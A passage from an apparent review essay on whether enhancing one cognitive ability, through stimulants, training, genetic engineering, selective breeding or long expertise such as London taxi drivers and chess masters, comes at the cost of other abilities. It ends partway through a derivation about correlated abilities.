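The stimulants some students take to study better have shown only modest benefits in healthy people. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate improve learning, mainly when the test comes after a delay. A meta-analysis described in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* found that methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or executive function, the skills used to plan and control behaviour. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* found no effect on cognition at any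 of the doses tested, although the drug made people feel better. Many volunteers already scored at or near the maximum on the attention tests, which left little room for improvement.

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a task hard enough to avoid this problem. Forty volunteers aged 18 to 35 chose among items with different weights and values to pack the most valuable knapsack they could within a weight limit. Each person came in four times, at least a week apart, and received a different treatment each time, in varying order: a placebo, 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine or 200 mg of modafinil. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which. At each session, the volunteers tried eight problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt.

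People found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. The value of the knapsacks fell slightly but significantly, even though people tried harder. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on a problem and made six more moves (items put in or taken out). On dextroamphetamine, they spent 19 seconds longer and made seven more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and not significant.

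Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort by the average gain in value per move. This average fell on all three drugs, by as much as if the problems had become 1.5 points harder on a difficulty scale from 0 to 4. Some of the fall, however, follows arithmetically from making more moves. Someone who reaches 90% of the maximum value in 20 moves gains 4.5 percentage points per move. If the same person makes six more moves without improving the result, the average drops to about 3.5. The extra moves are wasted effort, but they don't necessarily mean that the person's thinking has got worse.

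The first full knapsack is better evidence, because people pack it before they do most of their rearranging. When people took the drugs, it shared fewer items with the best solution, which suggests that they were choosing less systematically. So the drugs seem to have increased persistence but made the search worse. This is probably a trade-off, though it differs from the one between persistence and flexibility, since a good search needs method as well as new ideas.

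People with above-average gains per move on the placebo also tended to fall below average on a drug, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's standing on the placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Luck wouldn't by itself explain this reversal, because a lucky first result can make the best performers look less exceptional the next time but wouldn't push them below average.

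An inverted U-shaped curve for dopamine could explain such a reversal, but not why people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine. Both drugs raise dopamine, so if a single curve decided the response, a person's starting level should determine whether both help or both harm. Scores on standard cognitive tests didn't predict who would benefit.

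In timed chess, players who think for longer risk running out of time. Franke and colleagues (2017) gave 39 tournament players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo before 15-minute games against a computer. All three drugs made the players think for longer and lose more games on time. Across all 3,059 games, the drugs brought no benefit. When the researchers excluded games lost on time and adjusted for game length, players scored better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo. Because the drugs caused some of the losses on time, this adjusted result is not a fair measure of their value in a timed game. It does suggest that the players could still play well and that the drugs had changed how they spent their time.

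### Do the drugs make people less creative?

If stimulants push people towards persistence, they should reduce creativity. Psychologists usually test creativity by measuring divergent and convergent thinking. Divergent thinking means producing many different ideas, such as uses for a brick. Convergent thinking means finding the one answer that fits, such as a word that links three others. The theory predicts the clearest losses in divergent thinking.

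Trials have mostly failed to find that enhancing one ability degrades others. In *When we enhance cognition with Adderall, do we sacrifice creativity?* (2009), Farah and colleagues gave 16 people Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, on one occasion and a placebo on another. The drug had no significant effect on divergent thinking. On the convergent thinking tasks, it tended to help low scorers, and on one of them it made high scorers worse. The researchers acknowledged that, with so few people, the lack of an effect on divergent thinking is weak evidence that the drug doesn't impair it.

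Müller and colleagues (2013) gave modafinil or a placebo to 64 volunteers. The drug improved planning and working memory at the hardest levels, improved delayed memory for visual patterns, and made the tasks more enjoyable. Its effects on creativity were inconsistent and not statistically significant. This null result is more informative than one from a trial in which the drug had no effect, because the same people improved on other tasks. Baas and colleagues (2020) also found that methylphenidate affected neither divergent nor convergent thinking in healthy adults.

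These trials make a large, general loss of creativity unlikely at ordinary single doses, but they could have missed a small one. A trial needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between drug and placebo. The trials also provide little evidence about the effects of taking the drug every day for a year.

### What people lose through cognitive training

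Cognitive training is a better test in one respect, because researchers who study it routinely measure abilities that people did not practise. They are looking for improvement on tasks quite unlike the training (far transfer), such as better reasoning after practice at remembering sequences, but the same tests would also detect losses.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala et al., 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music, chess and other programmes. Memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks. The programmes had little or no effect on abilities unlike those they trained, and the effect was zero once the researchers corrected for placebo effects and publication bias.

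People usually read this average of zero as bad news for brain training, but it is also evidence that practice at one thing doesn't regularly harm others. If it did, the average should have been negative. The zero also doesn't seem to come from some programmes helping and others harming, because after the corrections the results varied no more than chance would produce. The analysis can't rule out losses in abilities that nobody tested, and researchers choose tests on which they hope to see gains. For example, a programme that made people more persistent but less flexible could look harmless on a vocabulary test.

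Ball and colleagues (2002) assigned 2,832 people aged 65 to 94 to ten sessions of training in memory, reasoning or the speed of visual processing, or to no training. Each kind of training improved the ability it targeted but had no measurable effect on the other two. Unlike the stimulation experiments, this trial was large enough to detect quite small losses.

Ten sessions take up very little of a person's life. Between sessions, the participants kept reading, talking and solving everyday problems, which may have protected their other skills much as replaying old training data protects a network's. Experiments like these therefore can't show what happens when someone spends years on one skill and neglects the others.

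## Experiments on animals bred or engineered to learn better

Fruit flies live for weeks and mice for two or three years, so researchers can follow improved learning through an animal's whole life and into its offspring. They can also control the cause far more tightly than in people by comparing genetically altered animals with normal littermates, or selectively bred lineages with unselected ones.

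Researchers can choose when a genetic change takes effect. Vanderbilt University's medical centre (VUMC) describes mice with an added gene that blocks calcineurin, an enzyme that limits memory. Researchers can keep the gene off until the mice are adults, so it can't alter the developing brain. They can also keep it off while the mice learn a task and turn it on for the memory test, which separates its effect on learning from its effect on recall.

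### Mice with extra NR2B

In 1999, Joe Tsien and his colleagues engineered the mice behind Hills and Hertwig's question about evolution to make extra NR2B in the forebrain. NR2B is a subunit, or building block, of the NMDA receptor, which helps neurons register that two events happened together. The receptor opens only if a chemical signal arrives from one neuron while the receiving neuron is already active. Calcium then flows in and starts the process that strengthens the connection, or synapse, between the two. Receptors with NR2B pass current for longer than those with the subunit that is more common in adults, so they can let in more calcium.

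*Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) reviews experiments on mice with extra NR2B. These mice were better than their littermates at finding a platform hidden under water and at remembering that a particular chamber or sound had come with an electric shock. When the shocks stopped, they also learned faster that the danger had passed (extinction), so the extra NR2B did more than strengthen existing memories. The mice kept their advantage in old age, and the same change improved memory in rats.

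The advantage may not hold for both sexes. The 1999 experiments used only males. In a later replication attempt, male NR2B mice again tended to learn the water maze faster than normal males, but female NR2B mice tended to learn it more slowly than normal females. The NR2B mice were also no better than normal mice at recognising objects.

Two years after the original experiment, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) reported a drawback in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*. The extra NR2B had also reached two brain areas involved in pain. The mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly than normal to injections that cause inflammation. According to *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, their skin was still unusually sensitive to touch on the third day after one of these injections.

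Licking an injured paw is only an indirect sign of pain, and a mouse with a better memory might conceivably keep licking because it remembers the injury better. Another strain with enhanced memory counts against that explanation. These mice have a more active form of CREB, a protein that switches on genes needed for lasting memories. *Genetic enhancement of neuropathic and inflammatory pain* reports that they licked for only 141 seconds in the last phase of the same test, compared with 339 for normal mice, although the more active CREB increased their pain after nerve injury.

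A direct effect of NR2B on pain is more likely. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* describes the same increase in pain in a second line of NR2B mice. It also reports that lasting inflammation raises NR2B in one of the pain areas of normal animals, and that drugs that block NR2B make the animals less sensitive to pain. Either way, greater pain is a health side effect, not a trade-off between capabilities.

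### Stronger memories and flexibility

In 2009, Lehrer counted more than 30 strains of "smart" mice in *Small, furry … and smart*. In 2014, Lee listed 47. Some of those strains had become less flexible and others more flexible.

| Change to the mice | Memory that improved | Effect on unlearning or relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Extra NR2B | Hidden platform, fear | Faster extinction |
| Cdk5 removed in adulthood | Fear | Better extinction and reversal |
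| PKR removed | Hidden platform, fear | Better extinction |
| Extra AC1 | Objects | Slower extinction of fear |
| Calcineurin blocked | Fear, bad tastes | Worse extinction of both |
| FKBP12 removed | Fear | Worse reversal |

Reversal learning tests whether an animal can switch when the right answer changes. The mice without FKBP12, a protein that restrains one of the systems neurons use to make new proteins, learned the platform's first position as well as normal mice but did worse when the researchers moved it. They also preferred familiar objects to new ones and showed more repetitive behaviour when burying marbles. This is close to a true trade-off, since one genetic change strengthened a memory and weakened the ability to replace another.

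Two more strains in Lee's list were better at finding the platform but worse at remembering which chamber they had been shocked in. Both tasks depend on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that forms memories of places and events, so one kind of memory can improve while a closely related kind gets worse.

The upper half of the table shows that a stronger memory doesn't have to be harder to revise. Removing Cdk5 slows the breakdown of NR2B, so its effects may have the same cause as those in the NR2B mice. *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor* suggests why some changes to this receptor help and others don't. In mice with extra copies of ordinary NR2B, synapses strengthened more than normal and could still weaken. In mice with a hybrid version of the subunit, synapses also strengthened more but were less able to weaken, and the mice's memory got worse. A brain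 that can only strengthen connections probably has trouble telling what it has learned from background noise.

For most of the other strains, nobody has reported a deficit, often because nobody has looked for one. Mice that lost the gene *Dicer1* in adulthood learned better and had normal movement, anxiety and daily rhythms for up to 14 weeks, but these results are little evidence about their reversal learning or their health over the following year. Lee recommends that every laboratory with an enhanced strain run a standard set of tests, including tests of pain, social behaviour and flexibility.

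### Forgetting as a help to new learning

The hippocampus of an adult mouse keeps producing new neurons. Akers and colleagues (2014) found that increasing the number of new neurons after mice had learned something made the mice more likely to forget it. Exercise has this effect too, but *Memory Traces Diminished by Exercise Affect New Learning as Proactive Facilitation* notes that it causes less forgetting when researchers genetically block the extra neurons, so the neurons are at least part of the cause. Scott, Terstege and colleagues (2021), in *Adult neurogenesis mediates forgetting of multiple types of memory in the rat*, extended the finding to rats and to several kinds of memory.

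As new neurons mature, they connect to existing circuits and sometimes replace older connections. *Engram neurons* describes experiments in which limiting the connections new neurons could form stopped the forgetting, and encouraging more connections made the animals forget more, even without additional neurons.

The old memory may still be there. *Memory processing by hippocampal adult-born neurons* reviews work in which researchers recovered memories that mice had lost since infancy by using light to reactivate the neurons that had stored them. Like the language models that Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained, these mice had kept information that ordinary tests could no longer detect.

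Such forgetting can make an animal more flexible. Epp and colleagues (2016) found that extra new neurons weakened an existing memory in mice and helped them learn material that conflicted with it. The extra neurons didn't help when the new material didn't conflict with the old. Reducing the number of new neurons preserved the old memory but made conflicting material harder to learn.

Blake Richards and Paul Frankland (2017) drew on findings like these to propose that memory exists to guide decisions, and that an accurate record of the past is useful only as far as it helps guide them. In their view, forgetting helps by removing outdated information and by stopping an animal from relying on details of one episode that won't occur again. They compared the second benefit to preventing overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so exactly that it does badly on new ones.

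The argument is persuasive for a changing environment, but the evidence from new neurons doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting. According to the same review, mice with few new neurons also confuse similar memories more, so some of the flexibility in Epp and colleagues' experiment could have come from keeping the old and new answers apart. New neurons may not always weaken memories either. *Adult neurogenesis reconciles flexibility and stability of olfactory perceptual memory* used a computer model of the brain's smell system and found that new neurons could make memories last more than a month when they would otherwise fade within a week. The Cdk5 mice, which had better memory and did better at reversal learning, are also hard to reconcile with the claim that flexibility requires a weaker memory.

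### Fruit flies bred for learning

Tadeusz Kawecki and Frederic Mery bred fruit flies for learning by offering them two places to lay eggs, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple. For three hours, one also contained quinine, which flies find bitter but can't smell. The researchers then offered both fruits without quinine and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the fruit that had never been bitter. They switched the bitter fruit between generations so that an inborn preference for orange or pineapple wouldn't help.

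At the start, the flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within about two dozen generations, all the selected populations had evolved a clear response, as Kawecki reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*. Unselected flies could reach similar scores with enough training, but the selected flies learned faster. The selected flies also still remembered after three hours, while the unselected flies had lost most of their response after one.

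The improvement also transferred to a very different task. The flies had been selected over generations on a task involving the taste of fruit, but they were also better than unselected flies at learning that an odour predicted violent shaking. They still remembered this better a day after repeated training.

Flies selected for better learning were worse at competing for food as larvae. Mery and Kawecki (2003) put selected or unselected larvae in vials with larvae of a white-eyed strain, which served as a standard competitor, and too little food for all of them. Unselected flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, while selected flies made up about 55% in theirs. Crosses between the selected populations ruled out inbreeding as the reason.

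Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, measured how long the flies lived. Females from the learning populations had lifespans 15% shorter than those of unselected females, and males had lifespans 10% shorter than those of unselected males. The researchers also tested flies that other experimenters had bred for long life, and these learned almost 40% worse than normal when young.

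Such a two-way result is what genetics predicts if the same genes affect both traits. When breeders select for trait *X*, the expected change in another trait, *Y*, in each generation is

$$CR_Y = i\,h_X\,h_Y\,r_g\,\sigma_Y$$

where *i* measures how strictly they select, *h_X* and *h_Y* are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, and *σ_Y* measures how much *Y* varies between individuals. The genetic correlation, *r_g*, is the extent to which genes that raise one trait also raise the other. It is the same whichever trait the breeders choose. If it is negative for learning and lifespan, breeding for either should reduce the other, which is much better evidence of a shared cause than a loss in one direction would be.

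The trade-off between learning and competitive ability also seems to run in both directions. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found that flies that had adapted to poor food learned less well. However, other traits have a similar trade-off with competitive ability. *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete* notes that breeding flies for fast development or disease resistance has also made their larvae worse competitors.

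Forming a memory can have drawbacks of its own, separate from those of having the ability to form one. Mery and Kawecki (2005) found that flies became more vulnerable to drying out after training that produced long-term memory, which requires new proteins. Forming a type of memory that needs no new proteins had no detectable effect on this vulnerability.

With plenty of food, the learning flies developed as quickly as the unselected ones, grew as large and laid as many eggs when young. Kawecki points out that wild flies rarely live long enough to age, so the shorter lifespan may hardly matter to them, while competition between larvae probably does. The fly experiments provide much less evidence about mental costs. The breeding scheme selected flies that avoided a fruit that was no longer bitter, so it could also have favoured flies that were slow to update what they had learned. A reversal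 test would show whether it did.

### Guppies bred for brain size

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. Since they could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, they let each pair breed first, then chose which offspring to breed based on the parents' relative brain size. They kept three lines of each type. After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*.

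Large-brained females did better on a task that required them to tell different numbers of symbols apart. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) later supported this interpretation by finding, in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, that large-brained males learned their way through a maze faster.

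The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. This fits the idea that a body has limited energy for tissues that need a lot of it. But the researchers compared large-brained lines only with small-brained ones, not with an unselected line, so part of the difference could come from small-brained fish having unusually many young. However, *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* found that males from the large-brained lines had stronger sexual traits, and *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females survived better among predators.

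If a better memory made animals rigid, the large-brained fish should have struggled with reversal learning. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, using 96 females from the seventh generation. The fish learned which of two coloured discs hid food. The researchers then switched the colours ten times, each time after 30 trials and a two-day break.

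On the first trial after most switches, the large-brained fish made more mistakes because they remembered the old colour better. This was not a sign of rigidity, since they could not yet have known that the old colour was wrong. Over the following days, they learned the new colour faster than the small-brained fish. Neither group worked out that the colours would keep switching, and both did worse as the experiment went on. By the end of the last reversal, the large-brained fish were right 68% of the time and the small-brained fish 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

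### Costs to the mind and costs to the body

Breeding animals to learn better does not always have physical drawbacks. *Nasonia* wasps lay their eggs in fly pupae, and researchers bred them for ten generations to learn quickly which colour marked a good place to lay. *What are the costs of learning?* found that these wasps did not differ from unselected ones in lifespan, body fat, size or number of eggs. The improvement gradually faded after selection stopped, which suggests that fast learning had some small drawback that the measurements missed.

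Whether a change counts as a cost can also depend on where the animal lives. *The quick are the dead* reports that wild pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer than quick ones. Nobody had altered the birds, so something other than flexibility may explain the difference, but a higher score in the laboratory does not necessarily help an animal outside it.

Even so, drawbacks in energy, health or reproduction have better support than losses in other mental abilities. The fly experiments provide the strongest evidence, because several separate populations showed the same drawbacks and breeding for the opposite trait reduced learning. Mental losses were found mostly in individual strains of mice, and other strains with improved memory became more flexible. Animals bred for learning or for larger brains also tended to do better on mental tests that were not used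 to select them.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, since evolutionary biologists usually measure lifespan and offspring and seldom run many mental tests. They could have missed a modest loss in some untested ability. But if better learning always weakened other mental abilities, the flies should have done worse on the second learning task and the guppies on the maze and reversal tests, and the researchers found gains instead.

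## Observation of experts, savants and the general population

London's licensed taxi drivers are the best-studied example of people who have spent years on a single skill. To qualify, they have to learn "the Knowledge", which covers about 25,000 streets and thousands of landmarks within six miles of Charing Cross and usually takes three or four years. Unlike most leading musicians and chess players, they start as adults, so the effects of their training are easier to separate from those of an unusual childhood.

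### Taxi drivers and bus drivers

Eleanor Maguire and her colleagues published the first scans of London taxi drivers' brains in 2000, comparing 16 drivers with 50 men who didn't drive taxis. The drivers had more grey matter, the tissue containing neurons' cell bodies, at the back of the hippocampus and less at the front. According to Memory Key's *Latest London taxi driver study shows brain changes driven by learning* (2012), the drivers averaged 14.3 years of experience, and their hippocampus as a whole was no larger than the other men's.

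One part appears to have grown at the other's expense, as Colzato and colleagues' idea of competition for limited capacity would predict. But a brain region's volume isn't an ability, and outside this profession it may be a poor guide to one. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* mentions a study of 90 people that found no link between hippocampal volume and navigation. In *London taxi drivers*, Griesbauer, Manley and colleagues (2021) call the question unsettled, listing several smaller studies that did find a link.

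In *London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (2006), Maguire, Katherine Woollett and Hugo Spiers tested whether driving in London traffic could itself change the brain, whatever the driver knows. They compared taxi drivers with bus drivers, who spend as long on the road but follow fixed routes. Dixon's *Key Study* (2019) gives the sample as 18 taxi drivers and 17 bus drivers. The taxi drivers again had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus and less at the front, and both differences grew with years of experience. The bus drivers' brains showed no such relationship. The taxi drivers also knew London's landmarks better, but they reproduced less of a complicated line drawing half an hour after copying it.

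Dixon thinks the groups were similar enough to conclude, with some confidence, that driving a taxi caused the differences in the brain. That goes too far, because nobody assigned the men to their jobs, and men who already had an unusual hippocampus might be more likely to become taxi drivers.

Woollett and Maguire (2009), in *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, took 22 measures of memory from 20 more taxi drivers and 20 other men of similar age and IQ. These are some of the average scores:

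| Test | Taxi drivers | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which London landmarks are closer together (out of 10) | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Redrawing the Rey figure after 30 minutes (out of 36) | 19.7 | 24.9 |
| Redrawing the Taylor figure after 30 minutes (out of 36) | 19.4 | 22.4 |
| Attempts needed to learn the positions of 16 objects | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Objects put back correctly after 30 minutes (out of 16) | 9.4 | 10.9 |
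| Retelling a short story after 30 minutes (percentile) | 69 | 69 |

The drivers did significantly better on three of the 22 measures and significantly worse on five, while chance alone would produce about one significant difference. The five worse results came from the Rey figure, the object positions and a test of word pairs, which all require people to link new things together. On the Rey figure, the gap was nearly one standard deviation. The difference on the Taylor figure was not significant, and the drivers did about as well as the other men on attention, reasoning and memory for single items.

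The longest-serving drivers did not do worst on these tests, although they should have if the Knowledge were crowding out new memories. The drivers' scores were also unrelated to their grey matter. Woollett and Maguire suggest that the damage happens early in training, after which more driving adds little. It is also possible that men with a weaker memory for drawings are more likely to become taxi drivers.

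### Following the same men through training

To find out which came first, Woollett and Maguire (*Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, 2011) tested 31 controls and 79 men who were starting their training. Three or four years later, they retested 39 trainees who had qualified, 20 who had not, and all the controls.

This design is stronger than a comparison between drivers and other men because each trainee serves as his own baseline. His genes and schooling were the same on both occasions, so they can't by themselves explain a change. Comparing his change with that of the controls allows for ageing and practice at taking tests. The estimated effect of training is

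$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{trainees}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{controls}}$$

Before training, the scans showed no significant differences between the three groups. Afterwards, grey matter at the back of the hippocampus had increased in the men who qualified but not in the others. The front of the hippocampus had not shrunk. The increase is good evidence that learning the streets changes the brain. The men who qualified had studied for about 35 hours a week, compared with 17 for those who failed to qualify, but Woollett and Maguire point out that the successful men may also have been born with brains that change more readily.

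The evidence for a loss of ability is much weaker. After training, the men who qualified reproduced significantly less of a complex figure than the controls, and Woollett and Maguire conclude that improving one kind of memory may come at the expense of another. But these men had already scored lower than the controls before training, though not significantly so. The average scores out of 36 were:

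| Group | Before (Rey figure) | After (Taylor figure) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 22.4 | 21.9 | −0.5 |
| Did not qualify | 23.4 | 22.6 | −0.8 |
| Controls | 25.0 | 25.8 | +0.8 |

The two figures differ in difficulty, so one group's change in score means little on its own, but all three groups switched figures in the same way, so their changes can be compared. Relative to the controls, the men who qualified lost about 1.2 points, a fifth of the standard deviation between individuals. The men who failed lost slightly more. If learning the Knowledge caused the loss, those who learned it should have lost the most. Comparing each group's scores before and after training also showed no significant change.

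Scores from retired drivers also hint at a trade-off. Ten retired drivers averaged 17.5 on the Rey figure, compared with 15.4 for ten working drivers and 21.8 for ten retired men who had never driven taxis. The ability may partly recover once drivers stop using the Knowledge, but with only ten people in each group, the two-point gap between retired and working drivers could easily be due to chance.

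Redrawing a figure is also very different from a taxi driver's work. For *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* (2010), Woollett and Maguire showed 20 drivers and 18 other men a film of two overlapping walks through an Irish town that none of them knew. The drivers' sketch maps included an average of 9.1 of the 16 stretches of road, compared with 5.4 for the other men. The drivers were also better at putting landmarks in the order a walker would pass them. Their skill transferred to a new town, which is evidence against a general loss of spatial learning.

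The drivers had more trouble when the researchers changed London itself, using photographs of Bath to represent a rebuilt district. Their maps included about a third of the new stretches of road, compared with more than half for the Irish town. Several said they couldn't link the new parts to the old ones, and some recalled similar trouble when the Canary Wharf district opened. The researchers couldn't give this test to the other men, who didn't know London well enough, so the result doesn't show that the drivers were worse at it than anyone else. Woollett and Maguire think the drivers' detailed memories of the old streets interfered with learning the new ones, and compare this with the inflexibility of experts in other fields.

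### Chess players who miss a shorter win

The Einstellung effect is the tendency to miss a better solution because a familiar one comes to mind. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. After several puzzles with the same long solution, 64% of people failed to solve one that needed a simple method, compared with 5% of people who hadn't practised the long solution.

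Solving five jug puzzles doesn't make someone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested strong chess players on a position with two ways to win. One was smothered mate, a famous five-move pattern that most players learn as children, and the other was an unfamiliar checkmate in three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed the shortest win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out smothered mate but not the shorter win. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second version.

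| Players | Found the shorter win with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 100% | not tested |
| 6 international masters | 50% | 100% |
| 11 masters | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| 8 class A players | – | 63% |
| 8 class B players | – | 13% |
| 8 class C players (average) | – | 0% |

When smothered mate was available, the candidate masters did no better than average players did without it, although the candidate masters were three standard deviations stronger. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions badly underestimated the effect, guessing that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

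All the players spotted smothered mate first and then looked for a quicker solution, usually for less than ten seconds. The same researchers later used eye movements to explain why the search often failed, in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010). Players kept looking at the parts of the board that fitted their first idea, even when they believed they were searching for alternatives.

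The players' default had changed, but they kept the capability, because everyone who missed the shorter win found it once the bishop had moved. Bilalić and colleagues also showed the original position to some weaker players, and all of them missed the shorter win, so the candidate masters had not lost a solution they would have seen before becoming experts.

Among the experts, more skilled players were less rigid. Each additional 100 rating points multiplied a player's odds of finding the shorter win by about 3.7. The grandmasters found it after a median of seven seconds, so they didn't succeed just by searching longer. But there were only six grandmasters, and people who are already flexible may be more likely to reach that level. The risk of rigidity also seems greatest when the familiar move is good enough. In another chess experiment, the familiar move was a blunder, and every expert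 avoided it.

Expertise can also mislead people outside their own field. Bilalić and colleagues describe word puzzles with misleading links to baseball, on which people who knew more about baseball did worse. The evidence is weaker for another well-known example, in which waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than other people at judging the surface of the water in a tilted glass. A better-controlled replication found that people with experience of handling liquids were more accurate.

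In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, Dane calls the underlying problem cognitive entrenchment, meaning that a person's organised knowledge of a field has become very stable. Dane argues that it depends on the task environment and the expert's attention as well as on expertise, so experts can avoid becoming inflexible. The grandmasters' success supports the view that expertise needn't make people rigid. But the weaker experts had the same task and instructions, so their rigidity probably had more to do with how well they knew the alternative.

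### Does reading displace face recognition?

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for the brain to have evolved an area for it, so reading has to use tissue that would otherwise do something else. In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues looked for signs that learning to read weakens other brain functions. They scanned 63 adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. In better readers, part of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responded more strongly to writing and slightly less to faces.

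Some competition between visual skills is plausible. *Psychological perspectives on expertise* describes research in which looking at cars and looking at faces interfered with each other more in car experts than in other people. But this interference occurs while someone is looking at both, so it doesn't show a lasting loss. Dehaene's scans measured brain activity, not how well people recognised faces, and they also showed that literacy strengthened responses to pictures across much of the visual cortex.

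Later studies suggest that learning to read is unlikely to weaken the brain's responses to faces or tools. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. The area that came to respond to words had previously responded weakly to tools, and it kept that response. Nearby areas that responded to faces stayed largely stable, and responses to faces in the right hemisphere increased as the children's reading improved. Hervais-Adelman and colleagues (2019) scanned about 90 adults in India with very different levels of literacy and found no reduction in the extent of the brain's response to faces.

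Van Paridon and colleagues (2021) directly tested how well 97 people from similar social backgrounds recognised faces and other objects. Some could read well, some a little and some not at all. Better readers were better at recognising both faces and objects, even after the researchers adjusted for general cognitive ability and familiarity with tests. The researchers didn't control who learned to read, so the study can't prove that reading improved recognition. But if learning to read seriously damaged face recognition, the better readers should have done worse.

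### Savants and skills that appear after brain damage

Savants have a striking skill, often in music, drawing, memory or calendar calculation, alongside a serious disability. Kim Peek, the inspiration for the film *Rain Man*, memorised thousands of books but needed his father's help to get dressed. One ability can therefore be excellent while others are poor, but the excellent ability may not have caused the others to suffer, since an unusual brain could produce both the skill and the disability.

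Nadia, an autistic girl whom the psychologist Lorna Selfe studied in the 1970s, seemed to show a trade-off between drawing and language. She drew horses in realistic perspective at three, when she could barely speak, and her drawing declined as her language improved. But the British artist Stephen Wiltshire, who is also autistic and was mute as a young child, learned to speak and continued to draw cities in detail from memory. Nadia's drawing may have declined because she lost interest or practised less.

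In a few people, a skill appears after brain damage. Bruce Miller and colleagues (1998) described five patients who became artists while developing frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys tissue at the front and sides of the brain. The team proposed that the left temporal lobe, which is important for language and meaning, normally suppresses visual abilities, and that losing function there released them. If so, the two systems do compete. But the loss came first in these patients, so their cases don't show that strengthening visual skills in healthy people would impair their language or understanding of meaning. Dementia can also make people less inhibited or more compulsive, and someone who starts painting for hours every day may improve through practice.

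Case reports can't show how often people become artists after brain damage, because doctors write them up only when a patient does something remarkable. To estimate the rate, researchers must also count the patients who gained nothing. Friedberg and colleagues (2023) searched the records of 689 people with frontotemporal dementia and related disorders, and found that visual creativity had emerged in 17 of them (2.5%). This is only the rate at which patients at a specialist centre took up art, and it doesn't measure how often a stronger ability weakens another.

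### Why abilities correlate across people

Savants attract attention partly because they are so unlike the general population, in which people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on nearly all the others. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and psychologists have since found it in hundreds of data sets. The correlations in this table are invented but typical. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests rank people identically, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

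| | Vocabulary | Visual puzzles | Arithmetic | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| **Visual puzzles** | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| **Arithmetic** | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| **Speed** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

A single dimension can reproduce the whole table. Give the four tests loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which are their correlations with that dimension. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings:

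$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

For vocabulary and visual puzzles, this gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The dimension is the general factor, and the average of the squared loadings is the share of the variation in scores it accounts for, here about 44%. Real tables fit less neatly. Verbal tests, for example, correlate with one another more than the general factor predicts.

The general factor is a statistical summary of the correlations between abilities, and psychologists disagree about what produces them. People may differ in something that affects every ability, such as health or the efficiency of their neurons. Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) showed with a model that these correlations could also arise without a common cause if abilities help one another grow during childhood, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn mathematics.

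Correlations across people don't show what happens when one person changes. Richer people tend to have larger houses and more expensive cars, even though money a family spends on its house can't also be spent on a car. The biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong used the same reasoning in 1986 to explain why traits that compete for food within each animal can still be positively correlated across a population.

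Suppose each person has an overall level *T* and a leaning *D* towards one of two abilities, with scores of

$$A = T + D, \qquad B = T - D$$

If *T* and *D* vary independently, the correlation between the two scores across people is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_T^2 - \sigma_D^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_D^2}$$

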